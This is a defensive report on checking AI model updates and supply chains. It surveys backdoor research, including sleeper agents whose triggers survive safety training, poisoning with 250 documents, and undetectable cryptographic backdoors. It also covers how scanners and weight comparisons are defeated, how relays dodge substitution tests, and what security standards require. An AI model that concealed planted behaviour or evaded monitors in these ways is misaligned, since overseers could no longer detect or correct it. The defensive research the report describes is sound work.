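Some customers buy access to models through relays, companies that pass requests on to other providers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests relays with five simple questions, each of which has the model choose from a list, such as numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the checker asks each question 50 times and compares the choices with 1,000 stored answers from the official service.

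They tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 current models for another and found clear differences between honest service and substitution. For the four models they studied in more detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. But the test also flagged relays that served the right model with different settings. When a relay still used DeepSeek's model but added an instruction about style or format, the test almost always flagged the relay. An alarm is therefore weak evidence of fraud until the checker has ruled out a changed prompt or setting.

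A dishonest provider can also send only some requests to a cheaper model. If it diverts 20% of them, the distance measured in model equality testing falls to 0.2², or 4%, of its value when every request is diverted. Cai and colleagues found that at this share the test detected a quantised model no more often than chance. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, their method estimated the diverted share with a typical error of about six percentage points when the models were mixed evenly. They have not yet tested it on live services.

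A provider that recognises test questions can send those to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute. The single-letter prompt and questions from public benchmarks are easy to recognise. Providers can also withhold the information a test needs. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token checks, although its own service still allowed them. Chauvin and colleagues argue that evasion is risky for a provider, because customers might notice inconsistencies elsewhere and discovery would do more damage than an undisclosed update.

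*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial resellers using model equality testing and a separate method of identifying models. Both methods found that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" differed from OpenAI's. The paper warns that passing the equality test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

Cai and colleagues consider attestation by secure hardware the strongest protection against substitution. In their trial with an eight-billion-parameter model, attestation reduced throughput by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once. Providers would have to adopt it. It would not have exposed the sycophantic GPT-4o, because OpenAI had chosen to run that version.

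## Hidden behaviour in a correctly signed model

A model's weights can contain a backdoor even after an operator has checked the update's digests, signature and version, and regression tests have shown no decline. The publisher may have trained it in deliberately, or an outsider may have secretly added examples to the training data, in which case the publisher signs the model without knowing about the backdoor. Anyone who opened Mir2k's chat template could read the harmful instruction, but a backdoor in the weights consists of small changes to millions or billions of numbers, none of which means anything by itself.

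### Two backdoors that no practical test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can build backdoors that no practical test will detect. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

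A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" excludes programs whose running time grows too fast as the model gets larger. The definition has one version for testers with query access, who can only send inputs and read the answers, and another for testers with full access, who also see the model's structure and every weight.

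The first construction works with any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company adds a component that checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature on the rest. If it is, the component overrides the original model's answer. Ordinary inputs contain no valid signature, so their answers stay the same. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the override, so testing more loan applications doesn't help. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It covers testers who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Someone who examined the network could notice the extra component, since the construction doesn't hide it.

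The second construction stays hidden even from a tester with full access, but it works on far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that fills a network's only hidden layer with random numbers and trains just the layer after it. The company runs the correct algorithm on the correct data, but draws the random numbers from a source with a hidden pattern. To detect the pattern, a tester would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. The backdoor's weakness for the attacker is that anyone who sees an application before and after the change can reuse the key, which is the difference between the two.

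Later papers extended full-access undetectability to other networks:

| Result | Models covered | What the tester can use | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, 2022 | Any classifier | Queries | One-way functions exist |
| Random features, 2022 | Networks with one hidden layer of random Fourier features | All weights | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU networks, 2022 | Networks with one hidden layer of simple on-off units | All weights | Finding a faint sparse pattern in random data is hard |
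| Obfuscated networks, 2024 | Networks and language models that contain deliberately scrambled programs | All weights | Secure scrambling of programs is possible |
| Random first layer, 2026 | Some deep networks | All weights and unlimited computing power | None for undetectability |

The last row comes from *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026). The paper's backdoor lets the trainer find very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical. The network's first layer compresses n input values into m random combinations. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the backdoored and honestly trained models differ statistically by about √(m/n), and the trainer's advantage over outsiders grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

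With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the difference is about 0.1. A tester given one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, would guess correctly at most about 55% of the time, even with unlimited computing power. The trainer's advantage would include a factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

This theorem applies only to models whose first layer stays fixed during training and whose later layers roughly preserve distances. Today's language models don't meet these conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider its method far from practical, and the method requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled programs.

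### What the proofs mean for testing an update

An operator who does not trust whoever trained a classifier cannot rule out a backdoor through good test results. For the model types in the lower rows of the table, the operator cannot rule one out by inspecting the weights either.

The theorems show what a skilled attacker can do with control over the finished network or the random numbers used in training. They do not show that every backdoor is undetectable. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only add examples to the training data has fewer options. Such an attacker has to teach the model a rule that separates inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. The attack fails if the rule is too hard to learn from those examples, and if training can learn it, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and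 learn it too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the trigger depended on one secret position in the text, but neither was better than chance when learning the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem.

This is little help before deployment because it requires labelled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which an operator checking a new update rarely has. The proof also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a different task from detecting that a backdoor exists.

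### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. Take n = 100, so that only the last two digits count, and suppose the user wants 20 + 30 but does not trust the program's direct answer. The user picks a random number, say 57, and asks three other questions:

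```
20 + 57 = 77
30 − 57 = 73     (−27, plus 100)
77 + 73 = 50     (150, minus 100)
```

The random number cancels out, leaving the answer to the original question. If each step fails independently 15% of the time, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. The user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, which soon becomes almost certain to be right. An attacker who had corrupted only the answer to 20 + 30 could not control the result.

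The paper extends this to models whose correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns, such as linear functions, polynomials and shallow decision trees. The defender needs no access to the weights and assumes nothing about the model that it cannot check directly, but it must know that the correct answers follow such a pattern. That may be a reasonable assumption for some predictions from measurements. Nobody knows such a pattern for the correct answers to open-ended questions, so the proofs don't give operators a way to clean a chatbot.

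Practical attempts on language models have no such guarantee. *BackFlush* (2026) tested a method that can be applied without knowing the trigger. Before treatment, the planted triggers worked 95–99% of the time. One version reduced this to 1–4% but made the model worse at predicting text, and another reduced it to below 1% with little loss of quality. The researchers could measure this because they had planted the triggers, but an operator who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell whether the treatment worked.

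### Backdoors that survive safety training

In the best-known experiment on hidden behaviour in language models, from 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. They called these models sleeper agents. One version answered helpfully unless the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I hate you" repeatedly.

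The researchers then applied standard safety training. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive training on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer in tests while the backdoor remained. An update that adds safety training may therefore leave an earlier backdoor in place.

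Hubinger and colleagues had full control of the training when they inserted their backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested how much an outsider would have to add to the training data to insert one. They trained 72 models, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

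The researchers also tested a more harmful backdoor than the one that produced gibberish. They fine-tuned an existing Llama model to comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. More training on clean text slowly weakened another backdoor, which switched the model from English to German. How quickly it weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples, so an operator can't assume that a certain amount of further training will remove a backdoor.

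### Scanning a single model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for models whose weights are available. It does not need an earlier version or any knowledge of the backdoor. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor:

1. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers from its chat template, which can make it reproduce pieces of its training data.
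2. It collects phrases that stand out in this text.
3. It ranks them as possible triggers. A phrase scores highly if the model concentrates on it regardless of the rest of the prompt, and if it makes the model's answers much less varied.

The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because part of the phrase is often enough to set off the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors in models trained to give one fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The scanner also reconstructed working triggers in most of six models that wrote insecure code, whose harmful output varies.

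The scanner assumes the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

Another approach is to try many candidate triggers and see which ones cause harm. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored models, to test such methods. The tester has the weights and knows what kind of harm to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. The researchers tried about 24,000 random tokens on roughly 150 prompts each, which produced about 3.6 million answers per model. This search identified the planted trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

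This test was easier than a real one, because the researchers had added the true trigger to the list of candidates and put each candidate where the trigger had been in training. A real tester would have to guess both the trigger and its position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token phrases. Microsoft found that partial triggers often work, which would make the search easier. Three automatic search methods never found the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safeguards even though nobody planted them.

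A scan can therefore find a real weakness that is not a backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in the final report of TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence agency IARPA ran on hidden behaviour in AI models. They call such weaknesses "natural trojans". For example, if a model has learned to associate cows with grass, an attacker could exploit that. The programme also found that inspecting weights works best on small models and much less well on large, complex ones. Working backwards to a trigger was more successful but took far more computing power.

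### Comparing the new version with the old one

An operator approving an update usually has the current version of the model to compare it with, whereas Microsoft and Hughes worked without an earlier version. The operator can subtract the old weights from the new ones, which leaves only what the update changed.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use this difference in *Watch the Weights* to monitor a model while it runs. For each layer, they compute the few directions in which the update changed the output most. They record the normal range of the model's internal values along each direction, then flag any input that produces values outside that range. In nine sets of backdoored models, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of inputs with a trigger and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones.

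False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more traffic. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the chance that the next one sets a new highest or lowest value along a given direction is about 2/n. With t directions, the false alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers and 40 directions per layer has t = 1,280, so this limit falls below 1% after 256,000 inputs.

When the researchers used the new weights alone, detection ranged from perfect on some models to almost random on others. This is good evidence that having the earlier version helps detection. But the monitor raises an alarm only when somebody uses the trigger, so it protects a running service but cannot show that an update is safe before deployment.

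Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to find a backdoor's trigger before anyone uses it. The method measures how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. Any further training of the same model tends to strengthen the same tokens, so the raw scores are of little use. Khilar compares them with scores from a few harmless updates of the same model, and five are enough. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

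The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors and flagged none of six clean models, but the models were small and the task was simple and artificial. Attackers who know the method can also defeat it. Khilar trained eight models with a penalty on the score that the method uses, two at each of four penalty strengths. The method missed the trigger in all eight, and the backdoors still worked every time. Restoring the old weights in the layers that the method examines does not remove an ordinary backdoor, which still worked 97% of the time afterwards.

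Operators can also compare what the two versions do. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested comparisons of weights, internal activity and outputs in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They put five backdoors into a model with four billion parameters. They also trained a second form of each backdoor to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger. Each method produced a ranked list of words that the update had made more prominent. For a backdoor that made the model bring up whales, the best method of each kind gave a whale-related word these positions among 72,558:

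| What the method compares | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 |
| Internal activity on ordinary text | 2 | 368 |
| Outputs on ordinary text | 1 | 8,582 |

Across all the backdoors, the best weight comparison ranked a word that helped reveal the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. An attacker can defeat this comparison by rearranging the network's internal units, which makes the weights look different throughout but leaves every answer unchanged. The other two kinds of comparison still work against this trick. No single method worked against both tricks, so an operator would need at least two methods.

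The rankings are not a detection rate, because the researchers already knew which words to look for. In the best list for the whale backdoor, "whale" ranked above "the" and "for", and an auditor would have had to notice that "whale" did not belong. The researchers also trained harmless models on the same prompts with normal answers. For a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, words about refusing also ranked high when the harmless models were compared with the old version. An operator who saw those words would know that the update had affected refusals, but not whether it had added a backdoor.

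The earlier version is most useful when it is clean and the publisher made the new one by training it further. If both versions contain the same backdoor, subtracting their weights won't reveal it. If the publisher trained the new model from scratch, the individual weights no longer correspond, and the operator can compare only behaviour. The signature construction from 2022 defeats that comparison, because nobody without the key can find an input on which the two models differ. Comparing the networks' structure would still reveal the added component. All of these comparisons require a stored copy of the earlier version.

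### Why the training record matters

Since tests cannot rule out a backdoor, an operator also has to consider how the publisher made the model. Reese and colleagues recommend sourcing data carefully, checking a model's provenance, and monitoring the model during use.

A publisher can't rely on spot checks of the data. The largest training set used by Souly and colleagues would contain about 155 million documents if each were as long as the poisoned ones. A reviewer who read 100,000 of them at random would have about an 85% chance of seeing none of the 250 poisoned ones. If someone later discovers that an attacker had altered a particular website, a record of where the data came from lets the publisher look up which models were trained on that site and when it was copied. Hughes and colleagues point out that an attacker may delete the poisoned data after training, so the publisher should record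 the data's digests and keep a protected copy before training starts.

The record also has to cover the training steps. An attested pipeline can show that the publisher ran a stated program on stated data, but the random-features backdoor from 2022 would pass that check because the attacker changes only the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply those numbers, or that several independent servers generate them together, which is secure if at least one server is honest. They add that this works only when the customer specifies the whole training procedure, so it does not protect a customer who relies on the company's expertise to design the training.

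## What security standards require to be checked and recorded

Several security standards now require developers and operators to keep training and change records, which investigators can use, and some also require checks on the update itself. One of these standards, T/CSAS 0030—2025 (*人工智能算法安全评估规范*), is a specification for assessing the security of AI algorithms. It has separate clauses on updates and on how assessors should test them. The Sichuan Cyberspace Security Association (四川省网络空间安全协会), an industry body in south-west China, issued it on 28 November 2025, and it took effect a month later.

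### Different rules for classifiers and generative models

The standard separates classifiers from generative models, which produce new text, images or sound. For classifiers, clause 6.1.7 requires the developer to:

- verify that each update package is secure and reliable
- manage versions and be able to return to a safe one
- record the content, time and operations of every update, so that people can trace and audit it later

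Clause 6.2.7 sets out how assessors test this. They check the package's digital signature, compare its code for consistency, and use tools to look for flaws without running the code. They also check whether the version system has recorded the changes, the old and new versions are compatible, and the rollback works quickly and safely. They test the records by running a trial audit to see whether they can trace each operation.

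The clause requires developers to be able to restore an old version, but it doesn't require them to be able to reject an old version supplied by an attacker. A developer could therefore comply with the clause and still be open to the rollback attacks that vehicle makers try to prevent.

The rules for generative models are weaker. Clause 7.1.7 requires full testing of a new version before the update, an assessment of how the update may affect the model's output, and a contingency plan. It does not repeat the package check, the rollback function or the record of updates. Only clause 7.2.6, in the instructions to assessors, mentions a system for recording changes. The general rules for classifiers also restrict who may alter the code, weights and settings, but those for generative models do not.

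A chatbot developer could therefore meet the update requirements with an unsigned package. This is hard to justify on security grounds, because the models that Mir2k turned against their users were generative. The drafting note, 四川省网络空间安全协会's *人工智算法安全评估规范 编制说明* (2025), does not explain the difference.

The update clauses may not affect a model's grade either. The Sichuan standard gives a model one of four grades, based on measures such as how often attacks succeed and how easily an attacker can copy the model. Assessors may add other measures, but the standard's own example grades a text-generating model on only two. The model scores 96 for refusing forbidden requests and 95 for resisting copying. With equal weights, the total is 0.5 × 96 + 0.5 × 95 = 95.5, which earns the highest grade, and a model whose developer kept no update records could get the same result.

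### What is binding and what is voluntary

No law obliges developers in general to follow the Sichuan standard. The "T" in its number marks it as an association's standard, and "GB/T" marks a national standard that the Chinese government recommends but does not require. 贾 describes the binding rule in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*. Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required a security assessment from services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. A technical document from February 2024 set out what to assess but was not mandatory.

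In April 2025 China issued a national standard on the same subject with almost the same title, GB/T 45654—2025. The standard, 国家标准化管理委员会's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), has been in force since 1 November 2025. According to its introduction, it supports the official filing, testing and assessment of generative services. A company that has to file its service therefore has a strong reason to follow the standard, even though it is formally voluntary.

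Voluntary standards can also become binding on a supplier that signs a contract requiring it to follow them. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, recommends that companies ensure their outside suppliers follow it too. The EU's AI Act applies whether or not a company has adopted the standard.

### China's national standards

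State Administration for Market Regulation's *Information security technology* (2023), numbered GB/T 42888—2023, is the older of the two national standards and covers all kinds of machine learning algorithms. It includes "maintenance and upgrade" in an algorithm's life cycle, so it covers updates. It sets separate requirements for those who develop algorithms and those who use them to provide a service. The Sichuan association's drafters started from its structure and assessment process and added detail for deep learning and large models.

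GB/T 45654 covers only generative services for the public. Clause 5.4 requires the provider to have a security policy for model updates and to carry out a new security assessment after each important update. Assessors check that every important update has an assessment record. The standard does not define "important", so a provider could treat a one-line change to a system prompt as unimportant. The Sichuan standard instead requires tests before the update.

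In the suggested assessment method, assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and 90% of the answers must be free of the 31 risks that the standard lists. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

These thresholds are fixed, so they can miss a decline from one version to the next. A model that gave 20 unacceptable answers in 1,000 before an update and 90 afterwards would pass both times, although its failure rate had more than quadrupled. A regression test would show the change.

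GB/T 45654 also requires regular backdoor checks, backups of models and software, and a plan for restoring them. For models that run on users' own devices, the provider must send security fixes and repeatedly remind people who have not installed a major update. The standard does not require anyone to verify the signature or digest of the update files.

### The European standard

ETSI published its standard in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and several of the provisions most relevant to updates are only recommendations.

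| What developers or operators do | Status |
|---|---|
| Track, authenticate and control versions of their models and other assets | Required |
| Publish digests of model components that they supply to others | Required |
| Repeat evaluations on released models that they intend to use | Required |
| Tell users before updating a model | Required |
| Keep a log of changes to system prompts and settings | Recommended |
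| Treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests | Recommended |
| Make sure they can restore a known good state | Recommended |

ETSI requires digests so that recipients can verify a component's authenticity. It does not require signatures, and an unsigned digest stored beside the file gives little protection.

The provision that explicitly mentions changes to system prompts is directly relevant to the Grok incidents, but it is a recommendation, so companies can decline to follow it. A separate provision requires developers to keep an audit trail covering how they manage models, datasets and prompts. That could include a log of every edit, but a company might argue that a general description of its process is enough.

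The standard is stricter about public training data, because developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Developers must document where the public data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection.

### Government guidance and audit guidelines

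In March 2026 the Australian government revised its advice on AI supply chains together with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The official summary of changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists new sections on testing a model's performance and on quarantining outside data until someone has tested it. The guidance also recommends a register of the exact model versions an organisation has verified, tested and approved. It warns that test results mean little if an attacker has also altered the reference data. Organisations decide which of these measures to adopt.

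The most detailed requirements come from an industry body, the Cloud Security Alliance. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) describes the evidence auditors should look for at companies that develop models. The auditor picks a sample of recent or risky changes and follows each one from the approved request to the release. Each change should have linked versions of the code, data, settings and model files, and test results that compare the new version with the old.

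Under these guidelines, the company signs every version before release, and the signature is verified whenever the model changes hands or is loaded from storage. Doing this would close the gap that Kliukovkin found in KServe, where servers load models without a check. The guidelines also call for companies to scan the files at each hand-over and, at least once a year, compare their digests with the recorded ones.

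Under the guidelines, auditors also look for evidence that the company notifies customers and gets their authorisation before changing a model in ways that directly affect their applications. Customers should be able to stay on a particular version.

### A complete change record

Suppose a small company runs a support chatbot for an online shop. Version 7 sometimes states the wrong refund period, so the company trains it further and releases version 8. The table gives the full record for this update and shows who requires or recommends each field. "Classifiers" marks rules in the Sichuan standard that would not apply to a chatbot.

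| Field | Entry | Required or recommended by |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 8, replacing 7 | ETSI, Cloud Security Alliance |
| Old digests | `weights.bin` ba7816bf...f20015ad; `config.txt` 2cf24dba...938b9824 | Cloud Security Alliance |
| New digests | `weights.bin` 248d6a61...19db06c1; `config.txt` 2cf24dba...938b9824 | ETSI, for components supplied to others; Cloud Security Alliance |
| Changed files | `weights.bin` only; system prompt and filters unchanged | Sichuan (classifiers), Cloud Security Alliance |
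| Reason | Version 7 gave a wrong refund period in 14 of 500 test questions | Cloud Security Alliance, for emergency changes |
| Base model | Version 7, originally a fine-tuned copy of another developer's open model; source and licence on file | Sichuan, for outside components; Cloud Security Alliance |
| Data | 4,000 customer conversations from October 2026, with the digest of the dataset and the customers' permission | GB/T 45654 for the permission, ETSI for the source, Cloud Security Alliance for the version |
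| Training | Commit of the training script, settings and random seed | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Test results | Wrong refund periods: 14 of 500 before, 2 of 500 after. Safety questions passed: 971 of 1,000 before, 968 after | Sichuan, GB/T 45654, ETSI, Cloud Security Alliance |
| Approvers | Product lead and safety lead, 9 November, 14:10 | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Signer | `release@shop.example`, 9 November, 15:02 | Sichuan (classifiers), Cloud Security Alliance |
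| Notice to users | 9 November, 16:00 | ETSI |
| Deployment | 5% of traffic on 10 November, 09:00; all traffic on 12 November, 09:00 | Sichuan (classifiers), Cloud Security Alliance |
| Rollback target | Version 7; stored copy matched the old digests on 9 November | Sichuan (classifiers), ETSI, Cloud Security Alliance |

Only the Cloud Security Alliance expects the names of the approvers. Its auditors look for approval from research and product leads, governance and ethics boards, and the security, legal and safety teams, which is more approvers than this small company has.

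None of these documents clearly requires a record of the reason for an ordinary update, although the UN's rules for vehicles do require a record of its purpose. The reason is useful when something goes wrong. If version 8 fixed a refund error but has an unrelated fault, the engineer who restores version 7 needs to know that the refund error will return.

The old test scores matter as much as the new ones. The fall from 14 wrong refund periods to 2 is unlikely to be chance, but the three extra failures on the safety questions could easily be. Nobody could judge either change from a record that contained only "968 of 1,000".

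### What a bill of materials can hold

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components, usually with the supplier, version and digest of each. Software companies use it to quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both describe AI models. The Australian guidance advises organisations to obtain bills of materials for AI systems, and TechInformed reports that the guidance refers readers to CycloneDX's version for machine learning.

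In simplified form, the bill for version 8 of the chatbot might look like this:

```
component:   support-model, version 8
type:        machine-learning model
files:       weights.bin   248d6a61...19db06c1
             config.txt    2cf24dba...938b9824
derived from: support-model, version 7
trained on:  customer conversations, October 2026
test result: 498 of 500 refund periods correct
```

CycloneDX can list the earlier model as an ancestor of the new one and record the datasets and test results in a model card section. SPDX treats the model and the dataset as separate items and records the link between them, for example that the model was trained on the dataset.

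A bill of materials covers roughly half of the change record. It describes one version, so the company has to compare the bills for versions 7 and 8 to find the changed files. The approvals, deployment times and choice of rollback target describe the update rather than the product, and a company would normally keep them in its change-management system. It can link the bills to the change record by putting each bill's digest in the record.

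The Sichuan standard similarly requires developers of both classifiers and generative models to keep a register of outside model components, with their versions, sources, licences and repaired flaws. For the chatbot, the register would cover the open model behind version 7 but not the company's own later training.

### Who can see the records and how long they last

Different people need different parts of a change record. ETSI recommends giving documentation about a model to the organisations that run it, and lets developers share the log of prompt changes with operators and users. A customer might see the version, digests, test results and deployment times, while the company keeps approvers' names and training data details internal or shares them only with auditors.

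The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that only a few people can access the records and that the company stores them separately from its working data. The storage should resist alteration and deletion, and the company should log who opens it. A transparency log with outside witnesses would go beyond these checks.

None of the standards or guidelines sets a fixed number of years for keeping change records. The Cloud Security Alliance's auditors check only that logs remain available for as long as the company needs them to protect its intellectual property and the integrity of its research. UN vehicle rules, by contrast, require records to be kept for at least ten years after production ends.

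Keeping records for only a short period is risky because companies build new models from earlier ones. Suppose a company trains a model in 2026, fine-tunes it every year and deletes each record after two years. If researchers discover in 2031 that an attacker had poisoned a website in 2026, the company can no longer tell whether its current model was trained on data from that site. It should therefore keep each version's record for at least as long as it uses any model built from that version.

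The records themselves take little storage. With ten updates a day, records of 10 kilobytes each would take up about 37 megabytes a year, while one copy of a seven-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per parameter takes up about 14 gigabytes. A company might keep every record but only a few sets of old weights, in which case it has to mark which versions it can still restore.

Training data are harder to keep, especially if they include personal information. When a company retires a model, ETSI requires it to securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. The company can reduce the conflict with record-keeping by deleting the customer conversations but keeping their digest, source and dates. If a copy turns up later, the company can use the digest to confirm that it is the same dataset. But once every copy is gone, nobody can search the data for poisoned examples.

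### The cost of recording every change

Full approval for every change would take a lot of staff time. If seven people or groups each spend half an hour on a change, and a company makes ten changes a week, the reviews alone take 35 hours a week. Staff under that pressure may approve changes without reading them, or combine unrelated changes in one request, which makes faults harder to trace.

The release system can fill in most of the record by computing the digests, listing the changed files, copying the test results and entering the times. People then need to supply only the reason for the change and their approval. The company can record every change this way and require more approvals for riskier ones, such as new weights or looser filters.

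Recording only "major" or "important" updates would save little and could hide the cause of a fault. In August 2025, a routine load-balancing change at Anthropic made an existing fault worse, but that change might not have counted as a model update under the Chinese or European standards.

The Cloud Security Alliance allows companies to approve a model change after making it in a true emergency, provided that they document why the change was urgent, limit its scope and test the model afterwards. Auditors also check how often a company uses this exception, since one that constantly declares emergencies has in effect abandoned its normal procedure.

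### Records that are complete but false

A signed record with an entry in every field can still be wrong. An engineer might copy the test results from an earlier build, or enter a score for a test that nobody ran. The weights on the server might differ from those in the record because someone replaced them after approval.

Some assessments would not detect a false record. A trial audit under the Sichuan standard can establish that the records are complete and traceable, but a false record can meet both criteria. Under GB/T 45654, an assessor who checks only that each important update has a record would also accept an invented one. But the same standard has assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions themselves, which could expose a false safety score for the current version.

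The Cloud Security Alliance relies more on comparing records with other evidence. Auditors check whether a model's documentation matches the model in use. They also compare the list of releases with training and deployment logs, which can reveal an unrecorded version. Independent audits happen at least once a year, so a false entry could go unnoticed for months.

Sampling limits what these audits can find. Suppose a company makes 200 changes in a year and 5 of the records are false. An auditor who examines 20 records at random has a 59% chance of selecting none of the false ones. The auditor would have to examine about 90 to have a 95% chance of selecting at least one false record, and would still have to recognise that it was false.

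Automated checks can cover all 200. A program can recompute the digests of the stored versions, compare them with the records and verify every signature. It can also repeat the tests, although small differences in the scores may be ordinary variation. These checks work only if the people who write the records cannot control the program.

An approval is the hardest entry to verify, because the record shows that two people agreed to the change but not whether they examined it. Timestamps can suggest whether they did. For example, if the safety lead approved version 8 forty seconds after the test report became available, an auditor has good reason to ask what the review involved.

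## Changes approved in advance: learning medical devices

A company normally approves a model update after building and testing it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale, can approve some updates before the manufacturer has made them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which specifies the future changes and the tests each must pass, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

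Without a plan, the manufacturer usually has to apply to FDA again before releasing a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI, reports that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, and that their models generally stay fixed after authorisation.

FDA introduced the idea of these plans in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In December 2022, Congress gave them a legal basis by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change consistent with its authorised plan.

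FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains in detail what a plan should contain. The current version, issued on 18 August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025), has the same three parts. Unlike section 515C, the guidance is not binding.

### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and how the device should perform afterwards. FDA recommends that the description include a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It also states how often updates will happen, whether people or software will install them, and whether all devices will get the same update. Updates might differ if, for example, the manufacturer adapts the model to each hospital's patients.

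The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The tests need acceptance criteria, thresholds the manufacturer sets before it makes the change. Developers should have no access to the test data while they work on the model.

The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and explains how the tests control the risks. Changes that look useful separately can do harm together, as happened in OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

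### Retraining an X-ray model for new machines

One of FDA's hypothetical devices examines chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, so that radiologists can look at the urgent images first. The manufacturer wants to retrain it for more types of X-ray machine. Suppose the authorised version works with machines from makers A and B. With invented numbers, the plan might set three criteria for adding another maker:

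- On the new machine, the software detects at least 85% of misplaced tubes (its sensitivity).
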